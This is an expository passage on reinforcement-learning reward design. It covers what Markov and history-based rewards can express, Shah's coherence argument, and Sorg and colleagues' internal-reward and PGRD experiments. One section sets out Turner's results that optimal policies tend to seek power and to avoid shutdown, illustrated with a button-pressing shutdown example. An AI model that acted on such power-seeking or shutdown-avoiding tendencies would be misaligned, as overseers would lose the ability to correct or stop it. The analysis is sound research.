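Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. For each set, an algorithm based on linear programming either found a suitable reward or showed that none existed. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are unlike the tasks designers usually have in mind, so these proportions are weak evidence of how often the problem would come up in practice.

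The example works if the reward can depend on the previous action. Let b be the previous action, and let the reward be 1 when the new action a equals b and 0 otherwise, including on the first step. With γ at 0.95, an agent that always goes the same way gets a return of 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 19. If the environment alternates between the two states, the policies LR and RL change direction at every step and get 0. The proof no longer applies, because the reward for an action in state 2 now depends on the action taken in state 1. Abel and colleagues leave rewards on histories to future work and ask whether the state would have to change too. In this example it does, because the reward is Markov only if the state includes b.

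### What no reward on histories can express

In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, memory does not help because the two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. They produce the same histories with the same probabilities, so every reward on histories gives them the same expected return. If a designer cares how the coffee robot would respond to a fire alarm, but the alarm never goes off, no reward on histories can give a robot that would respond correctly a higher expected return than an otherwise identical one that would not.

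A further limit comes from averaging. Let u(h) be the total discounted reward along the history h. The expected return of a policy π is

Σ P(h | π) · u(h),

which is linear in the probabilities of the histories. Now suppose that Ann and Ben have both asked for coffee and there is only one cup left. The designer thinks the fair thing is for the robot to choose between them at random, and strictly prefers this to a robot that always picks Ann and to one that always picks Ben. Let A be the history in which Ann gets the cup and B the one in which Ben does. A robot that picks each with probability one half has an expected return of ½u(A) + ½u(B), which cannot be larger than both u(A) and u(B). So always picking one of them is at least as good as choosing at random, whatever the reward. More memory is no use, since the history in which the robot happens to pick Ann is the same as the one in which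 it was always going to.

To make a robot choose at random between A and B, the designer could have it toss a real coin and observe the result. The toss is then part of the history, so the reward function can reward the robot for following it. The designer could also score the robot's action probabilities, for example by adding a bonus proportional to their entropy, a measure of randomness. Choosing between two options with equal probability has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. If u(A) = u(B), this scores higher than always choosing the same option by 0.69 times the weight of the bonus. But the bonus depends on the robot's policy, which can't be determined from a single history.

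### Risk, several objectives and what is possible

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study three classes of task that designers might want. They treat a task as a ranking of all policies because training often stops short of the best one, and the ranking of the others then matters. Their results are about Markov rewards. Whether a reward on histories would do better depends on whether the ranking is linear in the probabilities of histories.

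A cautious designer might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0. Economists model such caution by applying a concave function f to the return, so that each extra unit of return adds less value. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can express this objective when γ is at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all infinite trajectories in the same way, the return under one is a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant. Applying f preserves the ranking but does not change the returns in this linear way.

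A reward on histories can express risk aversion, because the expected value of a function f of the agent's total is still an average over histories. Suppose f is the square root, there is no discounting, and the agent chooses between a certain 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The designer can reward the agent at each step with the increase in the square root of its total. An agent starting from zero should take the certain 5, since √5 ≈ 2.24 is more than ½√11 ≈ 1.66. An agent that already has 100 should gamble, since √105 ≈ 10.25 is less than ½√111 + ½√100 ≈ 10.27. The agent therefore has to remember its total, and if the total has no upper limit, no finite reward machine can track it.

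With several objectives, a Markov reward can express a ranking based on their expected returns only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of those returns. This excludes, for instance, Skalse and Abate's rule of ranking policies by the lowest of the expected returns. A reward on histories can't express that rule either. Suppose the agent gives the cup to Ann or Ben, and whoever gets it has a return of 1 while the other has 0. Always picking the same person gives expected returns of 1 and 0, with a minimum of 0, while choosing at random gives ½ and ½, with a minimum of ½. The rule therefore strictly prefers the random choice to both of its outcomes. No reward on histories can do the same, because the expected reward of the random choice is the average of the rewards for the two outcomes. A reward on histories can instead rank policies by the average of the smaller return in each history,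 but here that average is 0 for every policy.

The remaining class, modal tasks, is about what the agent could do. Skalse and Abate's example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started. They prove that in any one environment some Markov reward ranks the policies as the task requires, but that, except in trivial cases, no single reward does so in every environment. Letting the reward depend on history doesn't solve this, because the same history can occur in one environment with a way back and in another without one, and the reward is the same in both. The designer could list the states that have a way back, but that requires detailed knowledge of an environment the agent is supposed to explore for itself. Or the reward could depend on the agent's learned model and use its estimate of what is reachable, which may be wrong.

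### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give an exact condition. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories and begin with the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in their theory of expected utility:

- Completeness: of any two distributions, at least one is at least as good as the other.
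- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a mixture of A and C is at least as good as the same mixture of B and C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A preference satisfies all four if and only if there is a function u on histories such that one distribution is at least as good as another exactly when its expected u is at least as high. The designer can then pay the agent the increase in u at every step. For a new transition t after the history h, the reward is

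r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history h followed by t. These rewards add up to u, apart from a constant, so every goal that meets the axioms has a reward on histories. In general, computing it requires complete memory of the past.

Preferring a random choice between Ann and Ben to choosing either one outright violates independence. Let A be choosing Ann and B be choosing Ben, and suppose A is at least as good as B. Under independence, mixing each option half and half with A preserves that order. Mixing A with A gives A, and mixing B with A gives the random choice, so A must be at least as good as the random choice. If B is better, the same argument works with A and B swapped.

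Some goals violate continuity instead. A designer might care first about keeping decorations intact and use coffee only to break ties. Intact decorations without coffee (A) are then better than broken decorations with coffee (B), which are better than broken decorations without coffee (C). Any mixture of A and C that gives A a positive probability is better than B, while C alone is worse than B. So no mixture is exactly as good as B, and no reward on histories can express this goal. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards cannot express such strict priorities either.

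Completeness is also controversial. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals whose values cannot be compared. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as a possible example. They distinguish having no preference at all from indifference, such as being equally happy with an apple or a banana.

Bowling and colleagues also defend independence. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss that gives an apple or chocolate to an otherwise identical toss that gives a banana or chocolate, since the chance of chocolate is the same either way. This is convincing if all that matters is what one ends up with. But the designer of the coffee robot also cares how the cup was allocated, which the description "Ann gets the cup" omits. Adding the coin toss to the history restores independence, much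 as adding the bit m makes the coffee reward Markov. But if we may add anything to the description of an outcome, almost any preference can meet the axiom, and we then learn very little about goals from the reward hypothesis.

Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom for a Markov reward. Adding the same transition t before both A and B must multiply the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), which is between 0 and 1. The goal of delivering coffee on request violates this axiom. Without a request, delivering coffee is worth no more than waiting, so the difference in value is 0. After a request the difference is 1, which can't be obtained by multiplying 0 by γ(t). If the observation includes the bit m, "deliver while a request is outstanding" becomes a separate transition and can have its own reward.

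The discount γ(t) in this theorem can vary between transitions. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* shows that a plain sum of rewards requires a further axiom, additivity. Bowling and colleagues also extend their result to preferences held by a designer whose observations differ from the agent's. The designer can then supply a reward that the agent could not compute from its own observations.

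### Comparing ways to specify objectives

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. One counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The paper considers only policies that depend only on the current environment state, so a reward machine can affect how policies rank, but the policies cannot use the machine's state.

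There is no single scale from weak to strong. Reward machines, long-run average reward, formulas in linear temporal logic, nonlinear functions of the expected return, and rewards with an entropy-like term can each express a task that the other four cannot. Some of the 17 do form a sequence, however, in which each includes the one before:

| What the designer can score | Value of a policy | Example that the row above cannot handle |
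|---|---|---|
| Single transitions | Expected discounted sum of Markov rewards | |
| Transitions and machine state | Expected discounted sum of a reward machine's rewards | Paying for coffee only after a request |
| Whole trajectories | Expected value of any function of the trajectory | Paying for no more cups than people have requested, without a limit |
| The distribution over trajectories | Any function of the distribution | Choosing at random who gets the last cup |
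| The policy | Any function of the policy | The robot's response to an alarm that never goes off |

Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms can be optimised efficiently in general. A designer who picks a formalism further down the table can state more goals, but may therefore have no practical way to train an agent to pursue them.

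## When every behaviour maximises some reward

The tasks that Markov rewards cannot express in Abel and colleagues' work involve sets or rankings of policies. It is much easier to produce a single policy with a reward. Sorg and colleagues prove that a table of rewards over observations and actions can make a planning agent follow any policy defined on its observations, even if the agent plans with a false model of its environment.

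### A reward table that cancels the planning

Let C(o, a) be any table of scores for actions. If an agent doesn't look ahead at all, its score for an action is just the reward, so the designer can enter C as the reward and the agent will act on it. An agent that plans adds the discounted value of whatever it expects to come next. The designer can subtract this amount in advance:

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) · max C(o′, b).

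Planning without a depth limit finds the scores Q that satisfy

Q(o, a) = R(o, a) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) · max Q(o′, b).

Substituting C for Q satisfies the equation, because the amount the designer subtracted cancels the amount the planner adds. C is the only solution when γ is below 1. If the largest difference between two solutions were D, their discounted continuation values would differ by at most γD. The reward is the same in both, so D would be at most γD, which is possible only if D is 0. Planning therefore returns exactly C. T is the agent's own model, so this holds even if the model is inaccurate.

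Take two observations, x and y, two actions, stay and go, and γ = 0.5. In reality, going switches between x and y. One agent knows this, while another wrongly believes that going does nothing. The designer wants both agents to have the scores in the second column:

| Observation and action | Score C | Reward for the agent with the right model | Reward for the agent with the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
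| x, go | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| x, stay | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| y, stay | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| y, go | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The first agent expects to reach y if it leaves x. The best score at y is 4, so the designer subtracts half of that from 2, giving a reward of 2 − 2 = 0. The second agent expects to still be at x, where the best score is 2, so its reward is 2 − 1 = 1. Both agents leave x and stay at y.

The second agent does the right thing for a bad reason. It expects to stay at x and collect 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 2. It actually collects 1, moves to y and then collects 2 at every step, for a discounted total of 3. If the designer had rewarded it only for staying at y, both actions at x would have scored 0 and it would have had no reason to leave.

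The designer can use the same reward table for every model. The agents in this work choose each action with probability proportional to exp(τC), where τ sets how strongly they favour the highest score. With τ = 1, a gap of 2 between the scores at x means that the agent goes with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. Only the gaps matter, so the designer can lower all the scores at each observation until the best one is 0. The scores, in the order of the table, become 0, −2, 0 and −4. The amount to subtract is now 0 under every model, so the rewards equal the scores. These four rewards directly encode the policy and produce the same behaviour in both agents at every planning depth.

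This covers every policy that gives each action some positive probability. The designer can't exactly reproduce a policy that never takes a certain action, because exp(τC) is never zero, but can approximate it as closely as desired.

Sorg and colleagues tested the theorem on the bird that sees the whole grid. They gave it a fixed model that left out the walls between the corridors and let it adjust a full table of rewards during its life. The theorem implies that the right table exists for any model, and birds of every planning depth did eventually reach the best possible rate of eating. But learning took more than ten times as long as with a good model. Learning was slower with deeper planning and fastest for the bird that ignored the model altogether.

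### The same construction on histories

If the reward can depend on the whole history, the same construction works for policies that use memory. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) gives a one-line version. For any deterministic policy, let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy then gets a reward of 1 at every step, which is the most any policy can get.

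This needs a small change if the agent's actions can end the process. Suppose the policy switches the agent off at step five. An agent that disobeys at that step loses 1 but can then collect 1 at every later step. The designer can avoid this by giving a reward of 0 for following the policy and −1 for each departure from it, so that no policy can get more than 0, however long it runs.

Shah was responding to readers who conclude from coherence arguments that any sufficiently intelligent agent, including an AI system, will pursue goals in the world, and will be dangerous if its goals are even slightly wrong. Coherence arguments use cases such as an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. After three swaps it has the fruit it started with and is three pennies poorer. The arguments show that an agent that avoids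 such losses must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

Shah objects that the first step excludes no behaviour. A utility function of the kind above is maximised by a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of responses to every possible history. None of them seems to be pursuing a goal, and there is no particular way to exploit them. Shah adds that even an intelligent agent need not pursue a goal, because it could contain an excellent model of the world that has no influence on what it does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly argues that any observed history of actions is consistent with coherence, since the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history highest.

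The fruit trader can escape the charge of incoherence in the same way. If outcomes are whole histories, the trader may prefer a history with three swaps to one with none, and the three pennies are the price of the swaps. Philosophers of decision theory call this fine individuation, and adding the coin toss to the coffee robot's history was another example. If someone chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, we can avoid concluding that their preferences are circular by treating "Y when the alternative was X" and "Y when the alternative was Z" as different options. Two choices never happen in exactly the same circumstances, so this defence is always available, and behaviour alone can't prove that anyone's preferences are circular. We would have to ask the person whether the difference in circumstances mattered to them.

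Shah also applies the point to the claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, and the designer mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the resulting harm is minor. The claim is much more plausible if the error is in a high-level concept, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality, but this assumes a particular and fairly unusual kind of utility function.

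### Getting predictions back

The claim that an agent maximises some reward becomes informative once we restrict what the reward can depend on. In the example with x and y, an agent with the right model might get a reward that depends only on the observation, with a at x and b at y. If b is larger than a, the agent should leave x and stay at y. If a is larger, it should leave y and stay at x. The other two deterministic policies, always staying and always going, are optimal only if a and b are equal, in which case every policy is. Someone who sees the agent leave x can therefore predict that it will stay at y, unless it is indifferent. If the reward could also depend on the action, seeing what the agent does at x would not help them predict what it does at y.

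Limiting the complexity of the reward function also rules out some behaviours. Shah expects that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone has written down must be relatively simple. An arbitrary table over long histories would be too large to write down, because its size grows exponentially with their length. This excludes an agent with a separate random response to every long history. It does not exclude the twitching robot, whose reward function, "1 for twitching", is very simple. To exclude the robot too, we need to assume that the agent cares about outcomes rather than its own movements.

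*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues that coherence pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour, though it does not logically entail it. By goal-directed she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

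Such pressure is compatible with Shah's construction. Suppose the fruit trader cares about how much fruit and money it ends up with. Once it notices that it keeps paying for swaps that lead back to the fruit it started with, it has a reason to make its preferences consistent. But if it likes the swaps for their own sake, it has no such reason. The pressure to pursue outcomes efficiently therefore depends on the agent already caring about outcomes, at least somewhat.

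There are good reasons to expect that many AI systems will, or will at least behave as if they do. If developers train a system by scoring the results of its actions, training tends to eliminate policies that waste effort going in circles, because they score poorly. Shah agrees that nobody would deliberately build the twitching robot. He claims only that this is a fact about the people who build agents, and that intelligence or coherence alone does not imply it. I think he is plainly right about that, and the critics' best arguments all add an assumption about what the agent's preferences are about.

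### What most reward functions favour

Even if every behaviour maximises some reward function, we may still be able to say what most reward functions favour. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study this for rewards on environment states. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by averaging the best achievable return from a state over many reward functions.

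For example, suppose each state's reward is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. An agent stuck in a dead end gets ½ per step on average, for a discounted total of 5. An agent that can settle in either its present state or a neighbouring one picks the better of the two, and the larger of two such numbers averages ⅔. Its expected total is ½ for the first step plus 9 × ⅔ for the rest, or 6.5. Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where the agent can be shut down or destroyed, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

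The argument works by rearranging rewards. In a small example from Turner's later work, an agent can go left, where there are two terminal states, or right, where there are three (ignoring the option of staying at the start). It seeks the highest long-run average reward per step, so only the state where it ends up matters. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the two left states with those of two right states moves the best reward to the right and makes right the better choice. Repeating the swap restores the original function, so two different left-favouring functions can never turn into the same right-favouring one. At least half of the rearrangements of any reward function must therefore favour right, counting ties.

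We can also count this case directly. If the five rewards all differ, each terminal state has the highest reward in a fifth of the arrangements, so going right is optimal in 3/5 of them. The general theorem guarantees only 1/2 because it relies on fitting whole copies of the smaller set of options into the larger one, and only one full copy of a set of two fits into a set of three.

But designers rarely choose a separate reward for each state. Turner next let the reward depend only on the shape drawn on the state. The terminal states on the left are triangles, and those on the right are circles and stars. A reward function now consists of three weights, one for each shape. If the weights are 5, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them, and the agent goes left only in the two where the triangle gets the 5. The guaranteed share for right rises from 1/2 to 2/3 because the triangle's weight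 can be swapped with that of either shape on the right.

Features can also weaken the tendency. If the only features are "survived" and "died", swapping their weights gives an even split between reward functions that favour survival and those that favour death, although the agent might be able to reach a thousand times as many states by surviving. Some features remove the guarantee. Suppose the features are the agent's coordinates, and going left leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). If both weights are negative, the agent goes left. Swapping the weights leaves both negative, so no rearrangement turns this reward function into one that favours right.

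The general condition is that the rearranged reward function must be one that a designer might plausibly have chosen. In another of Turner's examples, an agent plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*, and its reward is a weighted sum of its final resources. If a resource has a positive weight, the agent learns to collect as much of it as it can. If only negative weights are plausible, the agent learns to throw its resources away, and there is no real tendency to seek power. The share of rearrangements is therefore a count of possible reward functions, and it can be treated as a probability only if we have some reason to think that designers are about as likely to choose one arrangement as another.

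### How the domain changes the tendency

Turner also compared utility functions with different domains. He found that optimal agents have no general tendency to seek power when utility is defined over histories of actions and observations, a strong tendency when it is defined over histories of observations alone, and a moderate one when reward is defined over states. He has since called it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying a trained AI's goals.

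A small example shows why the order is so odd. An agent presses one of two buttons eleven times. The first press decides whether it stays on or shuts down. If it stays on, each of the next ten presses decides which of two rooms it sees next. If it shuts down, it sees only darkness, and its ten remaining presses have no effect. For each domain, we can count the options available if the agent stays on and if it shuts down. If the options all have different values, each option is the best in an equal share of the ways to assign those values. For rewards on states, suppose that the agent wants the highest long-run average reward and can stay in whichever state it reaches last.

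| What the value depends on | Options if it stays on | Options if it shuts down | Share favouring staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of actions and observations | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1/2 |
| History of observations | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024/1,025 |
| Final state | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |

In the first row, the 1,024 histories after shutdown differ only in which useless buttons the agent pressed. A utility function over actions can still value one of those sequences most, just as it can value twitching. Any function that favours staying on can be rearranged into one that favours shutting down, so the count doesn't help predict which the agent will do. This is the statistical counterpart of Shah's point.

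Ignoring the actions merges all 1,024 histories after shutdown into one but leaves the histories in which the agent stays on distinct, so nearly every arrangement favours staying on. Considering only the final state then merges most of the remaining histories too. This weakens the tendency to favour staying on, because the number of observation histories grows exponentially with time while the number of final states does not. Narrowing the reward function's domain can therefore create or weaken the tendency, depending on which differences between histories it removes.

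When a reward depends on the agent's memory, which row it belongs in depends on what the memory records. If the memory stores every action and observation, and each complete record has its own weight, the reward belongs in the first row. If the memory stores only the observations, and the reward also ignores the latest action, it belongs in the second. Two agents with equally large memories and equally complete tables can therefore differ in whether most of their possible rewards favour staying on.

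## Simulations of agents rewarded for recency, novelty and model error

A full table of rewards can make the bird follow any policy on its observations, but the designer still has to find the right weights. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* describes five experiments in which Sorg and colleagues also tried rewards with only two or three weights, on features chosen to make up for a particular weakness of the agent. In each experiment, they searched for the weights under which the agent earned the most objective reward. They then compared it with the same agent under the objective reward and, where possible, with an agent that did not have the weakness.

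### A bonus for what the bird has not done lately

The recency feature in these experiments is again 1 − 1/c, but c now counts the steps since the bird last took the same action at the same observation. The reward has one weight for this feature and one for eating.

In the first experiment, the bird could see the worm, and Sorg and colleagues varied its planning depth from 0 to 9. At each depth, they searched for the best pair of weights in runs of 10,000 steps, then tested that pair over 200 runs of 200,000 steps. The best reward did at least as well as the objective reward at every depth. At some depths, it helped as much as planning two steps further ahead.

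The gain from the recency bonus disappeared at both ends of the range of planning depths. At depth 0 this planner scores every action zero, so the bird moves at random whatever its reward. At depth 8 the look-ahead reaches the worm from every square, because the longest trip takes six moves, eating takes a seventh step, and the reward counts only from the satiated state that follows. A bird with an accurate model and this much look-ahead takes the shortest path to every worm. Its route does not affect where the next worm appears, so no other behaviour can earn more, and a recency bonus can at best leave the behaviour unchanged.

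Deep planning is much less useful when the model is wrong. In the second experiment, the bird planned with practically unlimited depth but saw the worm only when on the same square. With the objective reward, it ate 0.0000086 worms per step, which is fewer than two in 200,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 0.0060 per step, or about 1,200 in the same time.

The planning bird did worse than chance because its model still predicted a worm at the corridor end where it had just eaten. The bird therefore kept checking that end, the only one certain to be empty until it ate somewhere else.

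With the best recency reward, the same bird ate 0.0745 worms per step, or one every 13 steps. The weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for recency. The recency bonus has to be large because it does not correct the model's false predictions and must outweigh them. An agent that tracked which corridor ends it had ruled out, and used those beliefs to plan, ate 0.1153 worms per step. The bird with the recency reward thus ate about 65% as much as this unbounded agent, without representing where the worm might be.

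### Penalising errors in the agent's own model

In the third experiment, the worm alternates between the two right-hand corners of a grid with a dark room in the middle. The room covers two squares, and the bird's location sensor gives the same reading in both. The bird's moves fail 10% of the time and take it in a random direction. The bird predicts its location, the worm's location and its own hunger separately, and assumes that its next location depends only on its action and its current location reading. This assumption is false in the dark room, where a step down leads out from the lower square but not from the upper one.

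The model-error feature is meant to detect such places. For each possible next value of a variable, given an action and the readings that the model uses to predict it, the bird stores a running error μ, which starts at 0. Whenever the bird takes that action after those readings, it computes

δ = 1 − p if the value occurred, and δ = −p if it did not,

where p is the probability that the model gave the value. It then updates μ ← μ + 0.1(δ − μ). The feature is the average of μ² over the three variables.

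Averaging the errors before squaring lets the feature distinguish a wrong model from randomness in the environment. If an event happens 90% of the time and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, δ is 0.1 when the event happens and −0.9 when it doesn't, which averages to 0. In the dark room, errors come in streaks because the outcome depends on which side the bird entered from. If p stays at one half while an outcome fails to occur ten times in a row, μ falls to −0.33 and μ² reaches about 0.11. For a fair coin, with p correctly set to one half, μ² would average only about 0.013.

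A penalty on model error alone would cause trouble early in the bird's life, when its model is bad everywhere. Sorg and colleagues therefore added a novelty feature based on 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of times the bird has taken an action in a given situation. The feature starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 after nine tries and 0.001 after 999. A recency bonus does not permanently shrink with repeated tries, so it suits a bird that has to keep checking for new worms, while a novelty bonus suits one that needs to learn how a fixed world works.

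The best reward had weights of 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for model error and 0.047 for novelty. With this reward, the bird took the long way around. With the objective reward, it kept entering the dark room and leaving on the same side, expecting that it would sometimes come out on the other side.

A fourth experiment replaced the dark room with a fan that blows the bird away from the worm. On the fan's square, the bird's moves fail 95% of the time. The bird's location sensor works perfectly there, but its model ignores the fact that the wind depends on where the worm is. The figures below are worms eaten per step in the three experiments where the model is wrong:

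| Agent | Hidden worm | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Objective reward | 0.0000086 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best internal reward found | 0.0745 | 0.0895 | 0.0806 |
| Reference agent | 0.1153 | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The reference agent for the hidden worm is the one that plans with its beliefs. In the other two columns, it is the best agent that avoids the troublesome squares. Sorg points out in his thesis that 0.0903 is therefore only a lower bound for the dark room, because an agent that tracked its beliefs would probably walk straight through.

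The weights did not need to be exact. The reward tuned for the fan earned 0.0896 in the dark room, slightly more than the reward tuned there, so the search had not found the exact optimum. The reward tuned for the dark room earned 0.0782 with the fan. Rounding the weights to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 gave 0.0896 and 0.0801. This is encouraging for features that describe the agent's own knowledge rather than a particular place, but two small grids with the same kind of flaw are a weak test.

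Sorg's thesis also derives a novelty bonus from the agent's uncertainty. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, plans as if it were in the average one, and receives a bonus based on the variance of its beliefs. For a suitable scale of the bonus, Sorg proves a limit on how much experience the agent needs before it acts well. Unlike a count-based bonus, which treats all untried actions alike, this bonus is small wherever the agent's prior knowledge already settles what would happen. This is useful in Hunt the Wumpus, a game in which careless exploration can kill the agent permanently. Sorg reports that the variance bonus compared favourably with existing bonuses in that game.

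### Rewards that contradict the designer's preferences

In another of Sorg's simulations, an agent on a six-by-six grid can eat worms or use them as bait to catch fish. Worms are easy to get, but the designer values a worm at only 0.04 and a fish at 1. To catch a fish, the agent must carry a worm past barriers to the pond without eating it. The agent's reward depends only on its hunger, with one weight each for being satiated (after a fish), hungry (after a worm) and famished.

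Sorg varied the length of the agent's life from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, and a life of 25,000 steps is still too short for fishing to make up for the time spent learning it. Between these two lengths, the best agent reward strongly favours eating worms and heavily penalises eating fish, although the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward favours eating fish and penalises eating worms. The designer values worms too, but they are the bait, and an agent that eats them never catches fish.

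Sorg compared these agents with ones that received the designer's reward plus the best constant, which affects how much a learner explores at first. Those agents switched to fishing only when their lives lasted 40,000 steps. This rules out the explanation that the other agents did better only because the designer's reward was badly scaled.

Singh and colleagues let the environment vary as well. Their agent lives on a grid with two boxes, which stay in the same randomly chosen corners for its whole life. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the food escapes unless the agent eats on the next step, while the box is half open. Fitness is the number of meals. In one condition, there is no food in the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent does in that time can directly increase its fitness.

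The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions that depend on hunger and on whether the boxes are open, half open or closed. In the condition with late food, the best one gave 0.5 for being satiated with both boxes open and 0.3 for being satiated with one open. It also penalised hunger less while a box was half open than at other times, which made opening boxes worthwhile even when they were empty. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, so it already knew the way when the food arrived. An agent whose reward reflected only fitness tended to wait beside one box until it closed. Some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time, but they led the agent not to stop to eat.

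Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution can favour rewards for play and exploration because these behaviours contribute to reproduction later. The reward reflects what all the environments share, which is that food comes from opening boxes, while the agent learns during its life where its own boxes are. The simulation supports the claim that such rewards would be an advantage, but it does not show that natural selection would produce them, because the researchers searched a list of reward functions and did not simulate a population with inheritance and mutation.

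### How PGRD learns the weights

Searching through reward functions takes many simulated lives. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg and colleagues describe an algorithm that improves the reward during a single one. They call it PGRD, for Policy Gradient for Reward Design. It relies on the fact that planning turns a reward function into behaviour, so the reward weights θ are also parameters of the policy. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

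1. It plans from the present observation with the current weights, keeping the internal state fixed, and computes a score Q(a) for each action.
2. It computes how each score would change if each weight changed slightly.
3. It picks an action with probability proportional to exp(τQ(a)).
4. It observes the objective reward r and the next observation.
5. It changes the weights in the direction that would have made recent actions more likely, in proportion to r.
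6. It updates the internal state.

For the second step, the gradient of the score has nearly the same recursion as the score itself:

∇Qᵈ(o, a) = φ(i, o, a) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) ∇Qᵈ⁻¹(o′, b*),

where b* is the best next action according to the plan. The gradient is therefore a list of the discounted total of each feature that the bird expects if it follows its plan. This means that the bird can compute the gradient while it plans, and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

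For the fifth step, PGRD compares the chosen action with the average action and keeps a fading record z of these comparisons:

z ← βz + τ[∇Q(a) − Σ μ(b)∇Q(b)], and then θ ← θ + αrz.

Here μ(b) is the probability of action b, α is the step size, and β is a number below 1 that controls how quickly the influence of older actions fades.

Suppose the bird starts with the objective reward, so the recency weight is 0, and the worm is beyond its look-ahead. At a fork, it is equally likely to go left or right. The expected total of the recency feature is 1.7 on the right and 0.6 on the left, for an average of 1.15. If the bird goes right, the entry of z for recency increases by τ × 0.55, or 55 with the τ of 100 used in the experiments. When the bird eats a worm five steps later, this entry has decayed to about 32 if β is 0.9. With a step size of 0.003, the recency weight then rises by about 0.1. If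 the bird had gone left and found a worm, the weight would have fallen. After many meals, the weight reflects whether heading for neglected squares tends to lead to worms.

Sorg and colleagues prove that the weights converge under some technical conditions, including a fixed model and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. The weights typically converge to a local optimum of the objective return, so the resulting reward function may not be the best one overall. At depth 0, where the score is the reward itself, PGRD reduces to an older method that learns action preferences directly, without planning.

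### A full table against four weights

Sorg and colleagues ran PGRD on the bird that sees the worm, with planning depths from 0 to 6. One version used the full table of 135 weights, and the other used four weights, one each for the objective reward, a constant, the time since the bird's last visit to its square, and the time since it last took the action there. (Sorg's thesis lists 324 weights for the table, but the grid has only 27 observations and five actions, which makes 135.) They averaged the results over 130 lives and tuned α and β separately for each depth.

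At depth 6, the bird could already see every worm and gained nothing from changing its reward. At the smaller depths, birds with either the table or the four weights did better than birds with a fixed objective reward. With the table, birds of every depth approached the best possible rate of eating. With the four weights, birds of depth 3 to 5 approached that rate faster than with the table, but birds of depth 0 to 2 settled at a lower rate.

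The layout of the grid explains why the threshold is at 3. A bird that has just eaten at the end of the middle corridor must first walk back to the left edge, because there is no other way out. The worm is now in the top or bottom corridor, three moves away. A bird of depth 3 looks far enough ahead to reach it and turns the right way. A bird of depth 2 does not, even though its observation includes the worm's location, and a recency bonus can only send it to whichever corridor it visited less recently. None of the four features depends on where a distant worm is, so no choice of weights can correct this. The table can correct it because it has a separate weight for going up when the worm is in the top corridor.

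At depth 0, the bird considers only the reward for its current square and action. The time since its last visit to that square adds the same amount to every action, so it doesn't affect which action the bird chooses, and the reward cannot draw the bird towards a neighbouring square.

When Sorg and colleagues hid the worm, the order reversed. Birds with the four-weight reward improved at every depth, slightly at depth 0 and much more with planning, while birds with the table did poorly. The table could still produce practically any policy on the bird's observations, but no such policy is good enough, because the bird observes the same thing on the middle square of a corridor whether it is on its way in or out. If it always goes right there, it never comes back from an empty end, and if it always goes left, it never reaches the end. The best such policy chooses at random. The visit counters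 distinguish the two cases, because on the way in the bird visited the square on its left more recently, and on the way out the square on its right.

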